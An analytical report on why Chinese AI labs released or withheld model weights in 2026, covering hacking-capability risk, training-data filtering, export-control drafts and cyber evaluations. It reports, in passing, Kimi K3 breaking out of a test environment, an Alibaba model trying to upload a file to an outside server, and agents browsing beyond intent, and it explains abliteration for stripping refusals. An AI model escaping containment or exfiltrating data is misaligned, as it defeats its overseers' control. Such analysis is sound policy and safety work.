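The larger problem with using the index to judge danger is that an average hides individual skills. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max can't process images, yet it and the hosted version both scored 40. The same could happen with an ability that matters for safety. In an equally weighted average of nine tests, a model that gained 18 points on one test and nothing on the rest would rise by only two. None of the nine tests covers breaking into computer systems or making a pathogen, although better programming probably helps with the former. Two models with the same score could therefore differ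 greatly in what an attacker could do with them, and a lab that released one and withheld the other might have a good safety reason that the index doesn't reflect. Checking this would require tests of the dangerous skills themselves.

Rankings also change faster than companies can plan. Qwen3.8-Max was second among open models when it launched. Alibaba published the model's weights on 13 August, and the next day Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scored higher. Alibaba had promised the weights in July, before anyone outside the company could have measured the model properly, so if capability influenced the decision, Alibaba was relying on its own estimate.

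### Does it matter who is ahead?

Under a more promising version of the capability rule, a lab would close a model that beats everything people can download for free, and open one that doesn't. This would explain why Alibaba treats similar models differently, and some of its decisions fit. Qwen3.7-Max was near the top of the Chinese field in May, and Alibaba closed it. Qwen3.8-Max trailed K3 in August, and Alibaba opened it. Alibaba closed the September update, which scored 45. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives K3 a score of 44, apparently on the same version of the index.

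Alibaba's January and November releases don't fit the idea that the line between open and closed follows capability. In January, Qwen3-Max-Thinking was seven points behind Kimi K2.5 and also trailed the open models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, yet Alibaba kept it closed. In November, Qwen4-Max was behind K3.1 Pro.

Alibaba may be acting on its own tests, which showed Qwen4-Max ahead of K3.1 Pro at coding. But Alibaba also said Qwen3.8-Max was ahead of K3 in July, when it promised to publish the weights. The rule therefore fits only one of the two cases whichever results are used, August on the independent scores and November on Alibaba's claims. Capability might still be one consideration among several.

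Across companies, a lab's position in the field barely predicts whether it releases its models openly. Moonshot has had the strongest Chinese model, or one of the strongest, for much of 2026, and it releases its weights. ByteDance is behind, by its own chief executive's account, and keeps its language models closed. DoNews summarises an August report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had accepted slower progress in order to build its proprietary models without copying rivals' outputs. Tencent is also behind, but it releases Hy4 openly.

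A model's rank within its own company better predicts whether it will be closed, but only for some companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu usually keep a new best language model closed, while Moonshot and DeepSeek usually release theirs openly. Capability helps explain which model a company withholds once it has decided to sell one as a closed service, but not why Alibaba made that decision and Moonshot, with a model at least as good, did not.

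## Have the labs given risk as a reason?

Between August and November 2026, three Chinese developers said publicly that the danger of AI-assisted hacking had affected how they released a model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same for Hy4. Both labs then published the weights.

There is no clear example of a Chinese lab citing risk as its reason for keeping a flagship model closed. A lab could also cite risk as its reason for publishing a model's weights late or for changing the model before publishing them.

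| Model | Weights | What the developer said about risk |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | open after a two-week delay | hacking risk decided when it published them |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | open | hacking risk decided their form |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | open | hacking risk decided their form; it also tested for biological risk |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | closed | it described safety measures, with no known link to the closure |
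| Earlier closed Qwen-Max models (Alibaba) | closed | no known risk reason |
| Doubao flagships (ByteDance) | closed | no known risk reason |

All three developers that cited risk eventually published their models. Alibaba and ByteDance may worry about misuse just as much. A lab that lets anyone download a strong model has a reason to describe its precautions because it can expect questions about hackers, whereas companies are rarely asked to justify selling software as a service.

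### A two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks. During that time it would test and strengthen its safeguards, and selected security partners would get access first. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese lab giving risk as its reason for delaying a release.

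The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson describe how Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the weights came out. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. According to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Z.ai's announcement, the oldest flaw dates to 1981, and Z.ai had disclosed 53 findings and kept 2,383 under embargo.

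An embargo gives a program's maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough hardware could use the same model to look for the same flaws, so Z.ai had good reason to give maintainers a head start. But two weeks is short. Security researchers often allow about 90 days, and the volunteers who maintain old open-source code may need all of that time.

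Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished its tests, so it probably expected to publish the model whatever the results. It is unclear what result, if any, would have made it wait longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

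Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication. The model's Hugging Face card shows 410,074 downloads in one month. The delay could therefore reduce the danger only through work that Z.ai and the maintainers finished before the weights came out, or through safeguards that users left in place.

Around the same time, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. If Flash is much worse at hacking than the larger model, Z.ai was judging each model by its skills, as we would expect if risk were the reason for the delay. If Flash is nearly as good at hacking, delaying the larger model achieved less than it seemed to.

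### Moonshot's rule for open weights

In October, Moonshot went further than Z.ai by saying what kind of model it would try not to release openly. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes the company's aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

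Taken literally, this limit is loose. The "absolute" frontier presumably means the best hacking ability of any model, open or closed, so a model that only matches the best does not extend it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, paraphrases the aim more strictly, as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. But according to the same article, Moonshot also pointed out that K3.1 Pro was still behind the best closed models, a comparison that fits the looser reading.

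If the best closed model can carry out some difficult attack and no open model can, only the looser reading would allow Moonshot to publish a model that can do it too.

The difference is largest when few people can use the closed model. Anthropic, for instance, offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. An open model that was nearly as good at hacking would not extend the absolute frontier, but it would give everyone an ability that Anthropic had kept from the public. The marginal risk of releasing it could be large even if Moonshot had kept to its rule. The limit would also rise whenever an American lab built a stronger model, without any decision by Moonshot.

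Moonshot argued that open models can also improve security, because they help more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This benefit depends on the model being good at finding flaws, so Moonshot could not have removed that skill entirely without losing most of the benefit.

Moonshot had other reasons to look careful. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 had broken out of the environment meant to contain it, and researchers said this showed a lack of cybersecurity controls. NIST, the US standards agency, had evaluated K3's hacking ability, and the Chinese government had proposed export limits on hacking tools about a week before the launch. Moonshot would have felt this pressure even if its managers thought the model harmless. Its statement is therefore good evidence of what it did to the model, but weaker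 evidence of its reasons.

### How a lab removes a hacking skill

Developers train a large model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge, varied collection of text. Many labs then add mid-training, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen collection that often contains a lot of code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in an "environment", and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. An environment might be a simulated computer with a faulty program to repair and an automatic check on the repair.

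Hacking material can get into each stage of training by accident. Public code comes with security fixes and discussions of how attacks worked, and a large collection of programming tasks may well include security exercises. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found such material in its mid-training text and its reinforcement-learning environments. The company removed it from both and kept the general programming material.

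To see whether the cuts had worked, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that it had trained without them. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other version, but still far above K3. The two versions differ mainly in the removed material, so the comparison shows the effect of the cuts better than a single score would, but nobody outside the company has verified it.

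Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company took K3 and trained it further. The cuts could keep new hacking material out of this later training, but they presumably did not remove what K3 had already learned about hacking in pre-training.

Tencent drew its line between attack and defence. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists three subjects that the company filtered out of Hy4's training:

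- exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a flaw
- reverse engineering, or working out how a program operates without its source code
- penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses

Tencent kept material on identifying flaws and fixing them. Sunil and Baptista add in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company's security specialists tested the finished model and found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. Tencent also concluded that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. According to Inc. Russia, the model has basic knowledge of biology but cannot turn it into practical instructions for synthesis.

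Tencent announced these results on 4 November, when Hy4 went on sale, and said that the weights would follow later with a report on its safety testing. It had therefore done at least some of the testing by then, 16 days before it published the weights. Tencent said it wanted to be more responsible about "model training, open-sourcing, and release", which could include when it releases a model as well as how, but it did not give risk as the reason for the wait.

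Tencent also disclosed in October that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways Tencent had not intended. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had tried to get information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible.

### Why removal is hard in a good programmer

Fixing a software flaw and exploiting it start with the same work. A programmer who repairs a memory error has to understand which input triggers it, and will often write a short test that makes the program crash. An attacker can start from that test. If a lab removed every ability an attacker could use, the model would also lose much of its ability to debug.

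GLM-5.3 shows how closely the two skills can be linked. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from post-training. The company wrote in the model card that, as it scaled up this training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The gains were largest in the later steps of an attack, where the model turns a flaw into a working exploit. On tests of that ability, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

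Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the company is only partly right to call the new ability "emergent", which means that it appeared without the developer aiming for it. Z.ai may have aimed for a model that finds flaws and been surprised at how well it exploited them.

If so, Tencent's separation of attack from defence may be incomplete. Tencent kept the training on identifying flaws, and in GLM-5.3 skill at finding flaws grew together with skill at exploiting them. Tencent's own tests suggest that this did not happen to a dangerous degree in Hy4, but it might in a later model with more training of the same kind, or in Hy4 if someone else trained it further.

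K3.1 Pro is further evidence of this. Moonshot trained it on hundreds of kinds of task, with much more computing power than for K3's post-training, and it became better than K3 at exploiting flaws despite the cuts. Some of the ability needed for hacking is general. An agent that can work through a long programming job, try another approach when one fails and use a command line has most of the skills a hacker needs, even if it has seen few examples of hacking.

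Removing training data has one important advantage over training a model to refuse. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reports, cites The Decoder on a technique called abliteration. A user finds the pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights so that the pattern no longer occurs. This can stop the model from refusing, but it can't restore missing knowledge, though further training can.

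How hard that is depends on how much is missing. Someone who fine-tunes K3.1 Pro or Hy4 on exploits starts with a model that is already excellent at programming, so they may not need many examples. A user can also put a description of an attack technique into the prompt, or let the model search for one online. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect, and that no current method could eliminate the risk.

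The labs gave up little by taking this measure, which makes it harder to judge how strongly they feel about the danger. Moonshot, for example, could still advertise K3.1 Pro as almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 on a leading test of command-line work. A lab that gave up an important source of sales or a top ranking would show more clearly that it put risk first. Still, the labs had no need to give up more if this measure removed much of the danger.

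### Has anyone closed a model because of risk?

Qwen4-Max is the most likely example of a model kept closed over risk, because Alibaba announced safety measures and withheld the weights at the same launch. Stan reports that Alibaba kept training data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. Alibaba also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

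Some press reports suggest a link between these measures and the closure. Ding and Anderson write that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all scaled down their models' offensive abilities, and in the next sentence that Alibaba had launched its flagship without releasing the weights. They don't quote Alibaba as saying that one led to the other. Park read the launch post in detail and found no mention of the flagship's weights, so the post can hardly have given a reason for withholding them. Unless Alibaba explained the decision elsewhere, it has not given risk as a reason for the closure.

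The removal of attack data doesn't suggest such a tie either, because Moonshot and Tencent took the same kind of step and then published their models. If anything, removing the data is more useful for a model the lab plans to publish, because the lab can't control how people use it afterwards. Alibaba had promised smaller open models from the same generation of training methods, and it may have cleaned the data partly with those models in mind.

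A better argument that Alibaba made an unstated judgment about risk starts from the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear training. If this training mainly teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights could undo it, while Alibaba can keep it in place on its own servers. Alibaba also offers no fine-tuning of Qwen4-Max, which customers could otherwise use to remove refusals. It has also acknowledged the danger in general terms, presenting a report with Tencent and Huawei at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that warned that AI's ability to design pathogens posed a high risk to public health.

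All of this fits a decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed for safety, but a company that wanted to protect its hosting income would have acted the same way. Tencent signed the same warning about pathogens and still published Hy4.

Alibaba might have had reasons not to disclose that it thought a model was risky. If it said a model was too dangerous to release openly, customers and officials might ask whether it should be selling access to that model. It was already under scrutiny in October, when the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. On the other hand, safety would have been a flattering explanation for a decision that disappointed many developers, and Alibaba seems not to have used it.

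The earlier closed Max models give even less support to a risk explanation. *Alibaba Expands Qwen3 Family* reports that Qwen3-Max generally fell short of the leading Google and OpenAI models in Alibaba's own tests. If hacking ability followed general ability, a rule like Moonshot's would have allowed Alibaba to publish it. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba did not disclose that model's training data or methods, so outsiders could not have checked whether Alibaba had removed anything dangerous. Three months later Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, which scored higher on general tests. It would be odd for a lab to withhold the weaker model as too dangerous and then publish the stronger one, unless the weaker one had some unusual skill.

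A reduced release is not necessarily a safety measure. Alibaba cut vision and long context from the public version of Qwen3.8-Max, and neither is an obvious hacking skill. Moonshot and Tencent, however, each named the danger their cuts were meant to reduce.

ByteDance is not known to have given a safety reason for keeping Doubao closed either. Zhu Wenjia gave none in his December talk, though the company may have given one in an interview or a policy document that drew little attention. Baidu's Robin Li publicly defended closed models, but on commercial grounds.

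### Yao Shunyu's case against simply closing models

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has made the fullest public argument for releasing models openly despite the danger. He worked at OpenAI on two of its early agents, Operator and Deep Research, before joining Tencent in 2025. At a symposium in Hong Kong, days after the launch of Hy4, he said that models' ability in hacking, and soon in biology, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

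Yao shares this concern with the American labs that keep their best models closed, but he favours a mixture of open and closed models because it lets more people use AI for defence. He also wants labs to be careful about what they publish. An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* quotes him as saying that any company that works openly must be responsible and serious about safety. Since Chinese models are no longer far behind American ones, he thinks the whole industry should move carefully.

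His main example is the attack on Hugging Face. The company turned to Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 after safeguards meant to stop attackers kept American closed models from helping it.

The example supports Yao up to a point. The closed models refused, but a developer can fix that without publishing weights, for instance by giving approved security teams a less restricted version. Approval takes time, though, and a company under attack may not have arranged it in advance. The company may also prefer to keep sensitive logs on its own machines. If an open model is already available, the company can run it there without waiting for approval.

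It fits less well with Hy4, because Tencent filtered out subjects including reverse engineering, which investigators use to find out what malicious software does. Hy4 may still be good enough to interpret an attacker's commands, which is usually easier than devising the attack. But if filtering goes too far, defenders will get an open model that doesn't refuse their requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfil them.

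Yao's warning may come late for hacking. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The finding shows that criminals use open models, but not how much more damage the models let them do, because the attackers might have carried out the same attacks more slowly with older tools.

Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* reports security experts' objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Tencent's filtering weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it. Yao's argument can hold even if the filtering is imperfect, as long as an open model helps defenders more than it still helps attackers. Nobody has measured either effect well.

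Yao's position is harder to defend for biology, as he partly concedes when he says that attack and defence are more difficult to separate there than in cybersecurity. Work on a vaccine, for example, may require detailed knowledge of how a virus infects people. If labs can't remove dangerous knowledge without losing useful knowledge, they will have to choose between a model that is poor at biology and one that is risky to publish. Tencent has a reason to want the model that is better at biology, because Yao also announced plans for autonomous laboratories in which AI would run experiments from start to finish. With a mixture of open and closed models, the strongest biological models could stay closed, but it is unclear where Yao would draw the line.

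### Do the labs' safety frameworks set a limit?

It is unclear whether any of these companies has published a safety framework that commits it to withholding weights at a stated level of danger. Tencent has set a high-risk threshold for biology and says Hy4 is well below it, but the threshold limits publication only if Tencent has also decided to keep models above it closed. Z.ai helped Concordia AI write the framework that argues open models need a stricter risk limit than hosted ones, but it announced a date for publishing GLM-5.3 without saying what test result would cancel the release. Moonshot has named a condition, but it did so as an aim in a product launch, and the level it refers to changes whenever its competitors advance.

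## Could Chinese government policy explain the recent choices?

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of very large models and tools that write malicious software. Over the next month, Moonshot and Tencent announced models with reduced hacking ability, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights. Ding and Anderson present the reductions in hacking ability as following the government's proposal. If the labs were responding to officials, their caution is weaker evidence of how much danger they would accept on their own.

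Some researchers had expected the government to step in. In early July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego. Witzke thought China might conclude, as the US had, that the leading models were becoming too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

### What would the draft ban and restrict?

The ministries want to add the technologies to a catalogue that China has revised several times since 2001. Companies may not export a banned technology at all, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a Chinese law firm's guide, count six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI entries. The international law firm Akin goes through them in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), and four matter most for open weights:

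| Technology | Proposed treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code, varies it and evades detection | banned | meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | banned | none beyond the data |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | restricted | meets set benchmarks |
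| Weights, source code and other core technology of large models | restricted | passes any one of three tests of size or capability |

According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the thresholds for malicious code concern how often the AI succeeds at writing and running such code, getting past defences, breaking out of a sealed test environment and copying itself. Kimi K3 had broken out of a British test environment that summer, so Moonshot had a particular reason to look at this entry. One escape doesn't mean K3 met the thresholds, and it is unclear how officials would apply an entry about attack tools to a general model that can also write attacks.

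The entry on large models would affect more releases. It covers a model if any one of these is true:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the global top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) makes the entry sound narrower, as if it covered a model with two trillion parameters only if the model was also trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. The law firms treat important data as a separate entry, so by their reading a model can be covered because of its size alone.

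No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that much compute. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. If Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-Max, this gives about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. The parameter test includes inactive parameters, so mixture-of-experts models meet it much sooner.

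K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 already had more than two trillion parameters when the draft came out, and K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max passed that size afterward. Hy4 is well below it, with 770 billion. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models were also below two trillion in October, though ChinaTalk expects their next large models to exceed it.

The third test, which press reports describe as covering "world-leading" models, is vague because the ministries name no ranking body and accept several kinds of ranking, including overall performance, particular skills, number of requests worldwide, safety and training efficiency. A cheap, popular model of middling ability could qualify on requests alone. Hy4 might need a licence despite its size, depending on which ranking officials use.

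### Does publishing weights count as an export?

The ministries treat publishing a model that the draft restricts as an export, but one that would be easy to get approved. The commerce ministry answered questions about the draft on the day it came out, and IT之家 printed the answers in full. The ministry listed open-sourcing among the exports that would get an "automatic licence", which it described as approval more or less on filing. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls.

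A lab can't use the exclusion for public technology to avoid needing a licence for a new restricted model. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) points out that a model is not yet public when its developer first uploads it, so it would still need the automatic licence. Once the weights are published, the exclusion should apply to them. A banned technology gets no automatic licence, so a lab that wanted to publish a strong model would have good reason to make sure it didn't fall under the malicious-code entry.

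Selling access is easier still, because the ministry said that developers would need no export licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, where they receive only its output. But moving the weights to a data centre abroad counts as an export, even if customers only use an API. A developer that moves them to its own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence. Alibaba would therefore need no licence to serve Qwen4-Max from China, but it would need one to serve the model from its own servers in another country, even if it kept the weights private.

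The draft would make private deals harder than publication. A Chinese lab would need an ordinary licence to send the weights of a restricted closed model to an American cloud company. If the lab had already published the weights, the cloud company could download them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) relays Colville's concern that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers. That concern seems better founded for private models than for ones anyone can download.

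It is less certain how automatic the licences would be. Colville notes that China has an established procedure for automatically licensing imported goods, which usually takes ten working days, but none for technology exports. He expects open releases to continue and thinks officials mainly want to monitor them, but says the ministries could later use the procedure to delay or block a release. They have used ordinary licences this way before. In 2025, slow processing of rare-earth exports severely disrupted supplies abroad.

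The licensing rules still appear to be only a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November, IT之家 reports, and Akin's guide, posted on 20 November, still describes a draft, although the firm may have written it earlier. A registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register the listed technologies with the commerce ministry before transferring them. National Law Review describes registration as a filing, not an approval, so the requirement alone doesn't let officials block a transfer.

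The ministries listed sales of technology, licences for use abroad and changes of ownership as events that require registration, and left room to add others. They didn't name open-sourcing, but ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a social media account of the state broadcaster, which announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed open releases and licensing abroad. The report is some evidence that officials were letting releases through, though state media had an interest in showing that the system worked.

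### What has Beijing said about open models?

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released K3, Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risks.

Graham Webster, who analyses Chinese technology policy, disagreed a month later in Tech Policy Press. Xi's call for openness was part of the first of his four views on AI. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and the speech closed with a call for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates back to a 2017 government plan, before anyone was arguing about the weights of large language models, so it expresses general support for shared technology more than a judgment on any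 particular kind of release.

Webster concluded that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. He also argued that the government can't have regarded the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 as an unacceptable risk, because it could have stopped them, by law or by other means, and did not. This is reasonable, though officials can also allow a release because they haven't yet examined it closely.

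He doubted that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds, since the state already watches the platforms where anyone would have to organise, and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thought it entirely possible that hacking threats to Chinese interests would persuade them to favour control, but had seen no sign of it by August.

The October draft partly supports him. The commerce ministry cited the danger of attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems as a reason for the new controls. It also repeated Xi's words about open source, sharing and security, but put security before openness. That order may mean little, since an announcement of export controls would naturally begin with security. The automatic licence leaves the balance between security and openness as unsettled as Webster found it, because the same procedure could be a formality for one model and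 an obstacle for another.

Beijing may also want control for reasons that have little to do with danger. ChinaTalk classes the entry on large models among those that mainly protect intellectual property, unlike the entries on hacking. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking groups in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. If Beijing kept weights in China for either reason, it would be doing so to protect an advantage, not because it thought releasing them would do too much harm.

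In early November, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, added that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Ding and Anderson report that, according to an official, China intends to build security measures into the development process. That approach is closer to removing hacking material during training than to finishing a model and then withholding it. Their account includes neither the standards nor a date for them, so a lab could not yet have been complying with them.

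### Do the dates fit?

| Date (2026) | Government | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 July | Xi's speech (17 July) | Moonshot releases K3 (16 July); Alibaba promises to open Qwen3.8-Max (19 July) |
| August | | Alibaba opens Qwen3.8-Max; Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks |
| 16 October | draft controls; registration begins | |
| 23 October | | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro and promises its weights by 4 November |
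| early November | planning commission announces faster work on safety standards | Tencent launches Hy4 (4 November) and promises its weights |
| 15 November | comment period ends | |
| 16 November | | Alibaba puts the closed Qwen4-Max on general sale |
| 20 November | | Tencent publishes Hy4's weights |
| 4 December | | Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B |

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a press report, dates Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro to Saturday 24 October, not the 23rd, but this doesn't change the order of events.

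The timing is fairly consistent with government influence on how labs handle hacking skills. In August, after a short delay, Z.ai published a model that was unusually good at exploiting flaws. Within about a month of the draft, three other labs had announced that they were limiting such skills in their models. Tencent and Alibaba kept training on finding and fixing flaws while removing material on attacks. The draft similarly bans some attack tools but only restricts tools for finding flaws. However, security specialists make much the same distinction, so the labs could have chosen this approach without the ministries' influence.

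Moonshot is very unlikely to have made its cuts in response to the published draft, because it would have had only a week to filter the data, train the model and test the result. Tencent had 19 days, which is also short for a model of Hy4's size. But the commerce ministry said it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft. If Moonshot and Tencent were among them, they could have known what to expect months earlier. The ministry didn't say whom it consulted or when, and the summer's hacking incidents gave every lab a reason for caution regardless of the draft.

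Policy could also explain why Alibaba opened one flagship model and closed the next, a difference that is hard to attribute to commercial value. Two days after Xi praised open source, Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. It withheld those of Qwen4-Max a month after the draft put models of that size on the restricted list. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba published, has far fewer than two trillion parameters.

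The July part of this explanation is weak because K3 came out the same week, and two days is very little time for a company to reverse a policy on its most valuable models. The November part is weaker still, because Moonshot announced an open release of K3.1 Pro a week after the draft and went through with it, even though the draft would restrict that model just as it would Qwen4-Max. Both have more than two trillion parameters. Alibaba could have done the same, since an open release apparently required only a registration form for the time being.

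The draft even gave labs with very large models a reason to publish them early, because, as ChinaTalk points out, weights already public before the final rules take effect would be exempt. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Colville thinks the new controls might have covered it, because they extend to techniques for speeding up restricted models. If Alibaba had wanted to open Qwen4-Max but worried about the licensing rules, November would have been a better time than after they took effect.

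Open releases also didn't slow down much after the draft. Moonshot planned 12 days between announcing K3.1 Pro and publishing the weights, and Tencent took 16 for Hy4. Before the draft, Alibaba had taken ten days with Qwen3.8-Max and Z.ai two weeks with GLM-5.3. If registration lengthened the wait, it was only by days.

Alibaba was also closing models long before the draft. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025, 21 months earlier, and closed much of the rest of its range in April 2026. At most, policy is needed to explain why Alibaba didn't repeat the exception it made in August.

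Officials could still have discouraged Alibaba privately. Alibaba has a large international cloud business, so it may have been more reluctant than Moonshot to test a draft rule. Tencent is just as exposed and still opened Hy4, but Hy4 is under the parameter limit, so its release was less of a test. Neither Alibaba nor the government is known to have said that officials pressured the company over Qwen4-Max.

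## What release thresholds does the record imply?

Alibaba hasn't explained why it kept Qwen4-Max closed, so outsiders can't tell from the closure how much danger the company would accept in an open model. Labs usually don't disclose their release thresholds, and outsiders can only estimate them from what the labs publish and withhold.

When a lab publishes a model, it accepts whatever danger it knows the model poses, so that danger is a lower bound on the lab's release threshold. When a lab withholds a model because it thinks the model is too dangerous, the danger it perceives is an upper bound. Withholding a model to make money from it gives no bound, because the lab would have withheld a harmless model for the same reason.

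Suppose hacking ability could be measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and a lab publishes a model at 50 but withholds one at 60. If it withheld the second model because of risk, its threshold is between 50 and 60. If it withheld the model for profit, its threshold could be anywhere above 50, or it might not have one.

A lower bound depends on what the lab knew when it published. A test published after the weights can show that the release was dangerous, but not that the lab knowingly accepted the danger. The result does count as evidence when judging the lab's next release, since the lab has had a chance to read it by then. Each bound also applies to only one kind of danger, because a lab that publishes a model that is good at hacking might still refuse to publish one that could help someone make a pathogen.

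Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview provides evidence for an upper bound on a release threshold. The company gave the model only to trusted defenders because it could build complete exploits on its own (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic cited safety and turned away paying customers, so its threshold for general access in spring 2026 was evidently below Mythos Preview's level. No Chinese lab is known to have restricted a flagship model in the same way.

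### What Moonshot knew about Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In between, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US tested the model's hacking ability. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, four days after the results came out.

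The institutes revised their page on 12 August, but the figures on it now were probably there in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which seems to date from the week of the assessment, already gives the main ones.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
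| Simulated network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network attack, full completions | 1 in 10 | not stated | up to 7 in 10 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to TechInformed, the benchmark gives credit for 16 stages of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 could therefore score 32 per cent without completing any attack.

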